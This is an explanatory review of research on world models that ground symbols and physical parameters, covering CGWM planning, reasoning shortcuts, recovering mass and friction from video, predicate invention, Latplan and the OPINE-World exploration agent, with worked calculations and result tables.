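To plan, CGWM encodes the first image and then uses only the rules. It searches for the actions that make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible in the predicted trajectory. The search uses Gödel logic with added noise, which worked better for choosing between separate actions than for training.

Andreoni and colleagues then changed how the door behaves. In the original game, it stays open once the agent steps on the button. In the new version, it opens and closes on alternate steps, and crushes the agent if it closes while the agent is in the doorway. They gave CGWM new transition rules but did not retrain its encoder.

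| Planning test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a normal door and no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and the new door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more actions than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

This is the same kind of change as telling the car to stop only for pedestrians. The new rules refer to the agent, the button and the door, so an encoder that confused these symbols would have produced bad plans. The 94.9% success rate is therefore good evidence that the symbols have their intended meanings. CGWM also solved 88.4% of levels with three times as much lava, a test that changed the layout but not the rules. In Two Rooms, it failed mostly on levels that needed long plans, which suggests that the failures came from the search rather than the encoder.

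### How fair was the comparison?

CGWM received a description of the new door. LeWorldModel had neither the new rules nor any recordings of the door, and it has no component into which someone could insert a written rule. The gap between 94.9% and 7.2% therefore shows the advantage of being able to replace a rule when a person knows the correct one, but not how well either model would adapt if it had to discover the change itself.

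LeWorldModel also planned poorly in Two Rooms before the door changed. It solved only 37.8% of levels with a normal door and no lava, even though it had trained on that version of the game. Much of the gap therefore comes from causes other than the door change.

Two tests that the paper doesn't report would separate these effects. One is to have CGWM plan with the old rules, which would show how much the new rules contributed. The other is to train LeWorldModel on a few recordings of the new door.

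In other respects, Andreoni and colleagues gave LeWorldModel advantages. It had about four times as many training steps, a reward signal at every frame instead of three labels per trajectory, and a new image every five actions during planning. They also replaced its single vector with one for each cell, because the single vector lost track of the agent after a few predicted steps.

The saving in labels is less clear. In the hardest version of Two Rooms, the first image of a level includes at least one example of each of the six concepts. Since the encoder processes each cell separately and the graphics are simple, labelling the cells in a few images might teach it as much as the trajectory labels. The rules also take work to write. This version needs 16 constraints as well as the transition rules, and many of the constraints restate the game's behaviour in reverse, so that an observed effect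 can identify its cause. The work would be easier to justify with camera images, where individual objects are harder to label, but the method has been tested only on these two games.

### What if the rules are incomplete?

CGWM assumes that the designer knows all the rules, that each image shows the complete state, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that weaker rules may lead to reasoning shortcuts, but they did not test this.

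The rules for Two Rooms suggest how a model could be right with the wrong symbols. The goal and the lava both stay in place, and touching either one ends the episode. Two things distinguish them: separate labels for reaching each, and the constraint that there is exactly one goal. If the designer left out that constraint and combined the two labels into "the agent reaches the goal or the lava", an encoder could swap the two symbols and still satisfy all the remaining rules. A plan to reach the goal would then lead the agent into the lava.

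Leaving an object out of the rules can also make the encoder assign the wrong symbol. Suppose some cells contain a glass panel that always blocks the agent. A constraint requires any cell that blocks the agent to be a wall, unless it contains the door, so training will push the encoder to label the glass as a wall. The predictions will be right until someone adds a rule that treats glass and walls differently, such as one about what the agent can see.

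Random events might do less damage to the symbols than to the plans. Suppose the agent slips and fails to move in 5% of its attempts. Each slip on open floor then counts as evidence of a wall, while each successful move counts as evidence against one. If w is the truth of "wall" for a floor cell, the average loss from these two constraints is

−0.05 × ln w − 0.95 × ln(1 − w)

which is lowest at w = 0.05. The encoder would still treat the floor as almost certainly not a wall. But CGWM makes its whole plan from the first image, and the chance of making 15 moves without a slip is only 0.95¹⁵ = 46%.

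A system could learn the missing rules from data, but this creates more ways to get the right answers with the wrong symbols, the wrong rules or both. Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts. In their example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even, but gives −1 for the missing combination.

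In that case, the model distinguishes odd from even perfectly, and only the rule is wrong. A single training example with an even digit followed by an odd one would correct the rule, but labels for the symbols would not.

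## Can mass, friction and other physical parameters be read from video?

Reasoning shortcuts can give symbols such as "pedestrian" the wrong meaning, and the numbers in a physical equation can be wrong in a similar way. The car's rule allowed 27 assignments of its symbols, but a video of a sliding block fits any value of the block's mass. A parameter is grounded when its value matches what a ruler, scale or force gauge would show.

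### What motion determines

In the equation for the room, a pushed block accelerates at F/m − μg. When the agent lets go, F is zero and the block slows down at μg. A heavier block has more friction with the floor, but it also takes more force to slow down. These two effects cancel, so no video of the slide can reveal the mass.

Mass does affect the motion during the push, but only through the ratio of force to mass, F/m. On the smooth floor, the 6 N push gave the 2 kg block an acceleration of 1.04 m/s², and a 12 N push would give a 4 kg block the same acceleration. If the video also shows the slide after the push, we can measure the deceleration of 1.96 m/s² and add it to the acceleration to get F/m = 3 m/s². A robot that knows it pushed with 6 N can then work out that the block's mass is 2 kg. If the block stays still, as it did on the carpet, we learn only that μg is at least F/m.

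A model with the doubled values predicts this block's motion perfectly until someone changes the block. If a person puts a 2 kg load on top, the push alone would accelerate it at 6/4 = 1.5 m/s². Friction can cancel up to 1.96 m/s², so the block does not move. The doubled model gives 12/6 = 2 m/s² and wrongly predicts that the block moves.

We can calculate the ratio of two objects' masses from their velocities before and after they collide. Suppose block A hits a stationary block B at 3 m/s and continues at 1 m/s, while B moves off at 4 m/s. Momentum is conserved, so A's mass times 2 equals B's mass times 4, and A is twice as heavy as B. To get either mass in kilograms, we have to know the other.

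### From pixels to metres

A camera measures distance in pixels. If a block slows at 200 pixels/s² and a metre of floor covers 100 pixels, the deceleration is 2 m/s² and the friction coefficient is μ = 2/9.8 = 0.204. If a metre covers 80 pixels, the same video gives 2.5 m/s² and μ = 0.255. Calculating friction from the video therefore requires a known length, such as the width of the block.

A falling object can replace the ruler because we already know its acceleration. If a ball at the same distance from the camera accelerates at 980 pixels/s², then μ = 200/980 = 0.204. Finding the mass ratio from a collision needs no scale, since the pixel units cancel when we divide one change of speed by another.

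Measuring acceleration from video also requires a time scale. If a camera records 60 frames a second and the software assumes 30, every acceleration it calculates will be a quarter of the true value.

Small errors in position can also cause large errors in acceleration. Suppose each position is off by about one pixel, independently of the others. At 30 frames a second, an acceleration computed from three neighbouring frames has a typical error of about 2,200 pixels/s², eleven times the acceleration we want to measure. Fitting a parabola to a full second of video reduces the error to about 5 pixels/s².

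### Learning the constants in a known equation

Mao and Ruchkin (2024), in *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models*, built a world model around equations whose form is known but whose constants are not. They have revised the paper since, and it now compares several designs. In the two-stage design, an image passes through a general image encoder and then a second encoder that outputs physical quantities. Training has three steps:

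1. The image encoder learns to compress images so that a decoder can redraw them. It receives no physical labels.
2. With the image encoder frozen, the second encoder learns to turn its output into a physical state, such as a position and an angle. The labels for this step are approximate.
3. With both encoders frozen, the system fits the constants. It takes the states from two consecutive images, which together give the velocity, and uses the equations to predict a later state. It then adjusts the constants to bring the prediction closer to the label.

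As an example of the last step, suppose the block is at 1.00 m and, a tenth of a second later, at 1.30 m. With a guess of μ = 0.3, the equation for the room predicts 1.571 m for the next position. With the true value of 0.2, it predicts 1.580 m. The optimiser lowers μ to reduce this mismatch, which is only a centimetre. Over a full second, the two values of μ lead to positions almost half a metre apart, so longer predictions give a clearer signal.

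The one-stage design trains a single encoder. A fixed part of its output has to match the labels, and the rest stores whatever else the decoder needs to redraw the image.

Each design has a continuous and a discrete form. The discrete form replaces the image encoder's output with the closest of 512 stored vectors. In the one-stage version, part of each stored vector is a fixed physical value, and the state is the average over all parts of the image. If half the parts are matched to 1 m and half to 2 m, the position is 1.5 m. In an earlier version of the paper, Mao and Ruchkin found that networks with stored vectors of this kind ended up using only a few of the vectors, and left these networks out of the comparison.

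Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a definition of what such a model should achieve. There must be a mapping v from the model's internal vector z to the physical state, and it must satisfy

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the model's prediction step and dyn_phys is the true physics. Predicting first and then reading off the state must give the same result as reading off the state and then applying the physics.

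Their four principles are ways to achieve this. Designers should give each part of the vector a separate job. The physical part should change when the scene's physics changes, but not when, for example, only the brightness does. Training should use every available kind of label, from exact values to rough intervals. Designers should also divide the generated output into parts to make it easier to verify.

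### One stage or two?

Mao and Ruchkin tested all four designs in three simulated environments and collected 60,000 trajectories in each. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft fires its engines to land, and in Donkey Car, a small car drives round a track.

On Donkey Car, the two-stage discrete design had the lowest and most stable error of the two-stage methods over 30 predicted steps. Error grew much faster in sequence models without physical equations. The one-stage continuous design was about as good as the two-stage discrete design and sometimes better, while the one-stage discrete design was less stable. Mao and Ruchkin suggest that the smooth gradients of a continuous output help an encoder that learns to process images and estimate physical quantities at the same time, and that rounding to stored vectors removes visual noise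 when the two tasks are separate.

An earlier version of the paper reports errors for estimating the state from an image, without predicting ahead. The two-stage discrete design had a root-mean-square error of 0.103 on Lunar Lander and 0.013 on Donkey Car, compared with 0.162 and 0.072 for a baseline called iVAE. On Cart Pole, all the methods had errors between 0.002 and 0.005.

The researchers also checked whether the redrawn images kept the information a controller needs, by feeding the images to a fixed controller and comparing its actions with the right ones. Each table cell gives the result with exact labels, then the result with the least precise labels.

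| Design | Donkey Car, action error | Lunar Lander, correct actions | Cart Pole, correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, continuous | 0.12, 0.15 | 93.0%, 87.1% | 98.0%, 94.0% |
| One stage, discrete | 0.21, 0.32 | 85.5%, 78.3% | 95.0%, 87.2% |
| Two stages, continuous | 0.15, 0.22 | 86.2%, 80.0% | 95.5%, 88.0% |
| Two stages, discrete | 0.15, 0.19 | 91.5%, 84.5% | 97.2%, 92.5% |

The one-stage continuous design has the best average in every column of the table, although Mao and Ruchkin conclude that the two-stage discrete design is the best. The gaps between the two designs are about as large as the variation reported for each result, so the table does not clearly favour either. It does support Mao and Ruchkin's point that the choices interact, since discrete vectors improve results with two stages and worsen them with one.

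### Did the model recover the parameters?

Mao and Ruchkin plot the learned constants next to the true ones and report low relative error in all the environments, but the three cases don't warrant equal confidence.

Cart Pole has four unknown constants: the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole, the length of the pole and the force of each push. In the equations that the paper lists, the masses and the force appear only as ratios. A 1 kg cart with a 0.1 kg pole and a 10 N push moves exactly like a 2 kg cart with a 0.2 kg pole and a 20 N push. The motion therefore determines the length and two ratios, but not the individual masses or the force. If all four constants were free and their estimates were still correct, something other than the motion must have set the overall scale, perhaps starting values close to the true ones. A model with every mass and force doubled would also satisfy Peper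 and colleagues' definition, because its states and their motion would be correct.

Lunar Lander is a better test. Its two constants, the power of the main engine and of the side engines, act directly as accelerations in the equations, so the motion can determine them. However, the printed equations omit gravity. If the code matches them, the value fitted for the main engine in upright flight would be its thrust minus gravity.

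For Donkey Car, there are no true values to compare with, because the simulator has its own complicated physics, which Mao and Ruchkin approximate with a bicycle model. The model's one main constant is the length of the car, and the fitted value can compensate for other errors. If the wheels turned by only 80% of the commanded angle, the car would steer like one about 25% longer, and the fitted length would rise to match. The predictions might then be excellent even though the fitted length was wrong.

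In all three environments, the researchers chose the form of the equations in advance, so the results show how well the system fits constants and not whether it could find the right law.

### How weak were the labels?

Mao and Ruchkin made the labels from the simulator's true state to stand in for the rough measurements a real robot might have. For each quantity, they randomly shifted the true value, placed an interval around the result and took 50 samples from the interval. The training loss uses the average of these samples.

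Suppose a position can vary over 10 m and the interval is 10% of that range, the widest setting in the current version. The interval is then 1 m wide, and its centre is up to 0.5 m from the true position. The average of the samples has a typical error of 0.29 m, almost all of it from the shift. This error is large for one image, but it is as likely to be positive as negative. If each image gets its own shift, the average over 100 images of a block in the same place is off by about 3 cm. The 60,000 trajectories have at least 50 steps each, which gives at least three million images to average over.

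Real measurements often have systematic errors, which do not average out. If the true scale is 100 pixels per metre but someone assumes 80, every distance and every estimate of μ comes out 25% too large. The experiments show that the method tolerates random noise, but they do not test it on systematic errors such as those from a badly calibrated camera. Much of the grounding also comes from the labels, which name each quantity and fix its units.

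Another way to use rough labels could itself distort the parameters. For noisy positions p, Peper and colleagues suggest a smoothness penalty:

Σ (pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂)²

The expression in brackets is the acceleration times the square of the time step. The penalty is zero only for an object moving at constant speed, so a strong penalty would make a sliding block appear to have less friction than it does.

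### Real video without position labels

In *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their model without position labels. Their encoder turns each frame into a single number, and training adjusts the encoder and the constants of a given equation together until the numbers obey that equation. As in LeWorldModel, an extra loss term keeps the encoder from giving every frame the same output.

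Without labels, the encoder can choose its own scale, and Wang and colleagues worked out which constants this affects. Take a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches:

acceleration = −δ × velocity − α × position − β × position³

If the encoder outputs centimetres instead of metres, δ and α stay the same but β shrinks by a factor of 100² = 10,000. The video therefore determines δ, α and the sign of β, and one known distance is enough to find the value of β. For a pendulum, the damping and the natural frequency can be found without a known distance. But the frequency depends on gravity divided by length, so we have to know one to find the other.

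They tested the method on real recordings of a pendulum and of falling balls:

| Recording | Outside information | True value | Estimate | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Gravity | Length 0.50 m | 0.515 m | 2.92% |
| Pendulum, equation for small swings | Gravity | Length 0.50 m | 0.565 m | 12.92% |
| Ball falling, seen from the side | Diameter of the ball | Gravity 9.81 m/s² | 9.37 m/s² | 5.10% |
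| Ball falling, seen from above | Height of release | Gravity 9.81 m/s² | 10.15 m/s² | 3.35% |

These are good results for a method with no position labels. However, the estimates of the pendulum's length had a standard deviation of only 0.0012 m but were on average 0.015 m too high, so agreement between estimates is a poor guide to their accuracy. Using the equation for small swings more than quadrupled the error, because wide swings take longer than that equation predicts and the fitted length comes out too long.

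Each test involved one moving object, and the theory covers only systems that a single coordinate can describe. It therefore does not apply to Cart Pole, which has a linked cart and pole, or to two colliding blocks.

### Accurate positions, wrong drag

An encoder can also stretch its scale unevenly, so that a centimetre on the left of the image counts for more than a centimetre on the right. An object moving at constant speed then seems to speed up or slow down. If f converts true positions x into the encoder's numbers, the chain rule gives

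apparent acceleration = f′(x) × true acceleration + f″(x) × velocity²

The last term is false acceleration caused by the uneven scale. For a system like the spring, comparing different velocities at the same position reveals it, and Wang and colleagues prove that three velocities are enough.

Air drag is harder to read from video because, like the false acceleration, it grows with the square of the velocity. The two have the same form when an object moves in only one direction, but when the object also moves back, only the drag reverses.

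Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a cart on a spring. They varied how the cart passed through each position, and trained 50 models for each condition.

| Motion through each position | Median position error | Median drag error |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, six speeds | 1.18% | 44.97% |
| Both directions, one speed | 1.08% | 6.95% |
| Both directions, two speeds | 1.07% | 1.34% |

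The position errors are almost identical, but the drag error ranges from about 1% to 45%, so a developer who checked only the encoder would not notice the drag error. A few runs in the other direction would help, but more footage of the same one-way motion would not.

### Checking friction against something other than video

None of the real recordings above measured friction, and published friction tests have a problem with their reference values. *IRIS* (2026), the collection of real videos that supplied the pendulum, also includes a cone sliding down a slope. For a slope with angle α and a cone with acceleration a, the friction coefficient is

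μ = tan α − a/(g cos α)

On a 30° slope, an acceleration of 2 m/s² gives μ = 0.34. If a wrong scale raises the measured acceleration to 2.5 m/s², μ falls to 0.28. The benchmark calculates its own "true" value from this formula, using acceleration from tracked video and averaging the result over ten clips. A new method that makes the same tracking error would therefore appear correct. The reference values for damping also come from tracked video, but lengths and angles are measured directly.

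Tables of standard values are not much help in checking these estimates, because friction depends on the exact surfaces. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures gravity and friction in AI-generated videos, includes such values. But the accepted range for friction is so wide that the benchmark ranks models by how close they come to estimates from its own real videos. A force gauge would provide a check that doesn't depend on video. Pulling the block at constant speed takes a force of μmg, so dividing the gauge's reading by the block's weight gives μ.

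Perspective is another source of error. A block sliding away from the camera covers fewer and fewer pixels per second even without friction. The method in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) corrects for this by using the four corners of the block's top surface to convert its path to an overhead view. It then fits a parabola to the path and divides the deceleration by g.

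### Fitting a simulator to the video

When objects tumble or collide, their motion may have no simple formula, but a simulator can still reproduce it. *Digital Twin Generation from Visual Data* (2025), a survey, describes Galileo, a system that estimates mass and friction by trying values in a simulator and comparing the simulated motion with the observed motion.

A differentiable simulator makes the search faster because it computes how the result changes with each parameter. Suppose a block starts at 2 m/s and slides 1.02 m. With μ = 0.3, the simulator predicts 0.68 m, and its derivative shows that the distance grows by about 2.3 cm for each 0.01 decrease in μ. The next guess is therefore 0.15, which is too low, and the one after is 0.19, close to the true 0.2. Mao and Ruchkin fit their constants in much the same way, by passing gradients back through the equations.

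Some ambiguities are in the motion itself, so a better simulator does not remove them. It produces the same slide for a 2 kg block and a 4 kg block, so the derivative of the simulated motion with respect to mass is zero and the search leaves its first guess at the mass unchanged. Estimating a mass in kilograms requires a known force, another known mass or an assumption about the material. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could supply such an assumption by recognising steel or pine. A solid 10 cm cube weighs about 7.9 kg if it is steel and about 0.5 kg if it is pine, but a hollow steel box can look the same as the solid cube.

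## What happens when the vocabulary lacks a symbol the world needs?

Fitting a simulator to a video adjusts quantities that the simulator already includes, such as friction. If the model's state omits something that affects the outcome, no choice of values or rules will make every prediction right. The system then has to detect that something is missing and add a symbol for it.

Suppose a door opens on the third press of a button. The state records only where the agent and the door are and whether the button is down. The button springs back up after each press, so three presses produce this record:

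| Press | State before the press | Door after the press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent at button, door shut, button up | Shut |
| 2 | Agent at button, door shut, button up | Shut |
| 3 | Agent at button, door shut, button up | Open |

A deterministic rule gives one result for each combination of state and action, so it gets at least one of these presses wrong. The program repair loop can't fix this by rewriting the rule, because every program that reads only this state has the same limit.

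### Finding the contradiction

A system can find such cases by grouping its recorded transitions by state and action, then looking for groups with more than one result. If the world is deterministic and the state is complete, no such groups exist. But the test only works if the agent has taken the same action in the same state more than once. An agent that had pressed the button only once would find no contradiction and might conclude that the button does nothing.

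A group with mixed results shows that something is wrong, but several different causes could produce the same record:

| Cause | With the button | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state omits something visible | A lamp lights up when the next press will work | Add the lamp |
| The state omits something about the past | The door counts presses | Add a counter |
| One type covers two kinds of object | The agent pressed two similar buttons, and only one works | Split the type |
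| Perception error | The agent missed the button twice, but the encoder placed it at the button | Correct the encoder |
| Chance | The door's motor works on a third of presses | Predict probabilities |

The order of the results can help rule out chance. If each press opens the door with probability 1/3, the door will first open on the third press 15% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3), so seeing this once is weak evidence against chance. But if the door resets after each opening and first opens on the third press in all four rounds, the probability of that pattern by chance is about 1 in 2,000. A tally would not reveal the pattern, because four openings in 12 presses is the average expected by chance. Perception errors are harder to rule out, since they can also follow a pattern.

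### Adding a counter

A new variable, presses, removes the contradiction:

- presses′ := presses + 1 if the agent presses the button, otherwise presses
- door_open′ := 1 if the agent presses the button and presses = 2, otherwise door_open

The three presses now start from different states, with the counter at 0, 1 and 2, and each has one result. But no single image shows the counter, so the encoder has to use the previous state as well as the current image:

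sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Other additions would fit the record too. If the agent always presses once a second, a timer that starts at the first press would work as well as a counter. The agent would have to pause between presses to find out which is right. Numbering every step in the record would remove all contradictions, because no state would occur twice, but it would not help the agent predict the next step.

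### Building new concepts from old ones

A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of particular objects, such as behind(agent, b). Predicate invention defines new predicates in terms of existing ones. Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention*, built a system that does this while it plays a game. It receives each state as a list of facts. When something changes that no rule predicted, it builds new rules from templates such as

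P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)

If a rule needs a relation that has no definition yet, the system defines it from existing relations and stores the definition for reuse. The system deletes any rule that predicts a change that does not happen.

The test was Lava Crossing, in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid and dies if it steps into lava. The system invented a concept for moving and used it in the rules for both movement and death. By step 23, its model had 43 rules, 28 of which defined new concepts. The system reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, first succeeded in episode 129. The model also worked on a larger grid without further training.

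This comparison favours the symbolic system because it was given ready-made facts whose types a person had assigned by hand. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that a logic-based learner should win on a grid. The invented concepts have names like p5, but a person can work out what p5 means from its definition.

This method would not find the press counter. The current facts are identical before each of the three presses, so a concept defined from them has the same value each time. The missing information has to come from the image or the past.

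### Codes without names

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes Latplan, which derives all its symbols from images. It trains on pairs of images from before and after an action, with no labels for the objects or actions. One network compresses each image into a string of bits, and a decoder redraws the image from the bits. Another network sorts the changes in the bits into numbered actions.

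Latplan outputs a file that a standard planner can read, but the symbols in it have names such as z0 and z199. One action's conditions include z36 being true and z16 being false, and its effects include making z60 true and z87 false. Given a starting image and a goal image, the planner searches for a sequence of actions, and the decoder produces an image of each step. Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on image versions of six puzzle domains, including Sokoban and the 15-puzzle, and showed a 14-step solution to a 15-puzzle.

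Latplan's bits need not match any human concept, so it presents its plans as pictures. A person could try to interpret a bit by decoding states with it on and off and looking for a consistent difference, but there might not be one.

The bits can also change between nearly identical images, which Asai and colleagues call the symbol stability problem. The 15-puzzle has about 10¹³ reachable arrangements, and 44 bits are enough to number them all. The 200-bit code in the researchers' example can therefore represent the same arrangement in many ways. An unstable bit can hide a real contradiction by making identical states look different, or create a false one by making the same action appear to have two results. The researchers changed the training method to make the bits more stable.

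Latplan could learn a symbol for the lamp that lights up before a successful press, provided that the lamp is large enough that leaving it out would noticeably worsen the decoder's reconstruction of the image. It could not learn a symbol for the counter, because it encodes each image separately and assumes that the image shows the full state.

### State machines from sensor data

The missing symbol may also describe a robot's operating conditions. The same motor command can produce one speed on land and another in water, so a state that doesn't record where the robot is will lead to contradictions.

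*Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues, 2025) addresses missing symbols with a system called SWMPO, which builds a finite state machine from unprocessed, non-visual sensor data. The machine has a limited number of modes, each with its own dynamics, and transitions between them. In simulated environments, the researchers reused these modes to build models of new environments efficiently and to train a robot inside the model.

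SWMPO needs no labels, so a person still has to work out which mode corresponds to water. A state machine could also represent the press counter, with one mode for each number of presses. But SWMPO's modes are meant to capture regions with distinct dynamics, not to count presses that look identical.

### Asking a vision-language model for symbols

A pretrained model can propose symbols that already have names. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a system for robots, each new predicate is a short piece of Python code that can query a vision-language model. For example, Holding returns false if the robot's fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks the model whether the robot is holding the block. Other predicates, such as one that checks whether a balance has the same number of blocks on each side, build on existing ones.

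The system learns predicates in three steps:

1. The robot attempts its training tasks and records where each skill, such as picking up a jug, succeeded or failed.
2. A vision-language model proposes predicates that might explain the difference between success and failure, or describe what changed. It also suggests logical extensions of existing predicates.
3. The system searches for a small set of predicates whose rules allow each skill where it succeeded and forbid it where it failed.

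The last step uses the same kind of contradiction. If switching on a coffee machine worked in one state and failed in another described by the same symbols, a rule can separate the two only if it uses a new predicate, such as "the jug is in the machine". In one run of the coffee task, the robot started with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds, it had none and was using nine of the 46 proposed predicates.

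Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments, on tasks with more objects and harder goals than in training. It solved nearly all the tasks, about as many as a system with hand-designed predicates. A version that could neither query the vision-language model nor build predicates from other predicates had trouble determining whether the jug was in the machine, which blocks were too heavy to lift and whether the balance was level.

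The model sometimes proposed a suitable symbol but could not reliably recognise it in images. To distinguish heavy blocks from light ones, it proposed "is wood" and "is metal", but could not detect either reliably. Using black and white blocks didn't solve the problem, so the researchers switched to red and green. The resulting symbol depends on colour, not weight, and would be wrong if someone repainted a block. The model also could not reliably detect whether a jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves.

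Each query includes the previous image, the previous action and the predicate's previous value. This helps when the robot's arm hides an object, but the researchers did not test it on anything that has to be counted over several steps.

Two later systems use related methods. *ExoPredicator* (2025) prompts a foundation model to propose predicates and favours those that help a planner find, with less computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations, but it simplifies the perception problem. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) distinguishes predicates that use object features from those that use images, and learns rules for each of the robot's skills.

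### Images or a supplied list of objects?

These systems begin with very different amounts of information:

| System | Input | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Crespo-Fernández and colleagues | Facts about objects, with types assigned by hand | Definitions of numbered concepts |
| VisualPredicator | Images, plus supplied objects, object types, features such as position, and skills | Named predicates and their code |
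| Latplan | Pairs of images | Pictures decoded from unnamed bits |
| SWMPO | Non-visual sensor data | Unnamed modes |

Latplan starts from the least information about objects, and its symbols are the hardest to interpret. *Inferring Structured World Models from Videos* (Kapur, 2022) describes a system that takes a middle course, inferring objects and hidden properties from raw video but expressing them in a human-designed modelling language. The thesis evaluates the results qualitatively on Atari and mobile games.

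### How OPINE-World detects a missing symbol

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses contradictions to guide exploration. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. In the main test, the agent receives grids of colours and has to identify the objects itself. It writes a world model in Python, keeps plain-language notes on explanations it has not yet confirmed, and maintains a table of what happens to each type of object.

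Complete states rarely repeat, so the table groups observations by the object's type, the action and the types of neighbouring objects. It records which properties changed, but not by how much.

Suppose the player tries to move right ten times, and its position changes in six cases but not in the other four. The games are deterministic, so if the observations are correct, the group must combine different situations. To measure how mixed it is, OPINE-World adds one imaginary observation of each possible effect, which gives probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12. It then calculates the entropy:

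−(7/12) log₂(7/12) − (5/12) log₂(5/12) = 0.98

The maximum score is 1, and a group with only one observation would still score 0.92 because there is so little evidence. OPINE-World therefore multiplies each score by the number of observations, giving 9.8 for the mixed group and 0.92 for the single observation. It passes the groups with the highest totals to the language model that writes the program, along with properties that might explain the difference.

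In this example, the missing property is whether there is a wall to the player's right. Splitting the group gives six moves into open space and four blocked moves. The two new groups score 0.54 and 0.65, and their weighted average is 0.59, which is 0.39 lower than the score before the split. OPINE-World accepts a split if it lowers the average score by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group with three or more observations and 95% agreement. It leaves out exact positions and raw pixels when it looks for general properties to split on, because they could separate the results by treating each case as unique.

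The automatic suggestions use only the current observation, so they would not include a press counter. But the program can keep a history and define new properties from it. With 12 presses, a counter would split the results into three groups of four, and the results within each group would all agree. This split meets OPINE-World's separate test for program-defined properties.

### Where should the agent explore next?

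OPINE-World also uses the table to rank which combinations of object type and action to try next. If a combination's most common effect occurred in s of n observations, OPINE-World draws a random value from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, which represents the likely range of that effect's true probability. The combination's priority is one minus this value.

On average, an untested combination has a priority of 0.50. One with six matching results out of ten has a priority of 0.42, and one with 20 out of 20 has a priority of 0.05. The agent therefore gives more attention to untested or inconsistent effects than to consistent ones.

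Once a property explains the mixed results, OPINE-World calculates the uncertainty of each new group as 1 − s/(n + 1). This gives 0.14 for the six moves into open space and 0.20 for the four blocked ones. Further consistent observations bring both values closer to zero, and the agent can move on. The agent also receives a list of property values that it has seen but never tested.

A high priority does not identify the cause of the mixed results. Courtis and colleagues point out that the cause could be a missing property, an incorrect object type, a perception error or something hidden in the past. The agent has to test possible explanations, and the revised program must match the full record.

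### How much did the table help?

Courtis and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no table, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games:

| Measure | Full system | Without the table |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 78.4% | 58.2% |
| Levels completed, out of 183 | 160 | 126 |
| Games completed, out of 25 | 20 | 12 |

The largest losses occurred when the agent without the table missed a rule it needed to finish a level. In one game, it recorded at step 928 that an arrangement of pieces had failed, then built a similar one by step 972. In another, it overlooked a way to fire a projectile and scored 28.6%, compared with 84.0% for the full system.

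Random exploration did not make up for removing the table. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0% and the version without the table scored 53.0%. Replacing 10% of that version's newly proposed plans with exploration of a random object reduced its score to 39.5%.

The table also helps the language model write the program, so better exploration may not account for the whole gain. To test this, the researchers gave both versions the same record of 757 actions from one game. Over five runs, the full system's programs correctly predicted 83.9% of unseen transitions on average, against 71.6% without the table. The programs received the true object list for each starting state, so perception errors did not affect this result. However, the scores varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 9 and 12 percentage points.

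In the same experiment, a version with the table but no lasting notes accepted an average of 2.4 program-defined properties, compared with 0.8 for the full system, but its accuracy was only 66.9%. Resolving more contradictions in the record therefore did not mean better predictions elsewhere. The full system also needed fewer actions to complete the first three levels of this game, averaging 217 compared with 438 without the notes.

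Courtis and colleagues also report that OPINE-World raised the language model's score from 1.5% to 78.4%. This is weaker evidence about the table, because the 1.5% is for the language model without OPINE-World's other tools. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same model scored far above 1.5% with just a general coding harness, although those tests may have had different action limits and reasoning settings.

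### When the test misleads

OPINE-World assumes that the same action in the same complete state always has the same result. If a door opened at random, the agent could keep looking for a missing symbol that did not exist. Courtis and colleagues say that random environments would require probabilistic predictions and a different way to check the program against the record.

Exploration can also focus on details irrelevant to the goal, as it did in one of the 25 games. The full system uses many tokens, up to two billion in a single game.

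An agent may also lack a symbol without having seen any contradiction. In one game, OPINE-World's program had a rule that a gate stayed open after something pressed a plate. The early levels fit this rule because the relevant sequence of two presses had not occurred. In a later level, two presses showed that each one toggled the gate.

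## When predictions fail, how can perception errors be told from wrong rules?

If a program predicts that a gate will stay open and the gate closes, the program may have the wrong rule, or the encoder may have misread the image. In a simulator, researchers can distinguish these errors by replacing one component at a time with a perfect one and checking which replacement restores performance. The oracle state replaces the encoder's output, and the simulator itself replaces the learned rules.

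Suppose an agent plans its pushes in the room with the block. The encoder reads the door correctly in 80% of attempts, the rules are right in 50%, and an attempt succeeds only if both are right. If the two kinds of error are independent, the success rates are:

| State | Learned rules | True rules |
|---|---|---|
| From images | 40% | 80% |
| Oracle | 50% | 100% |

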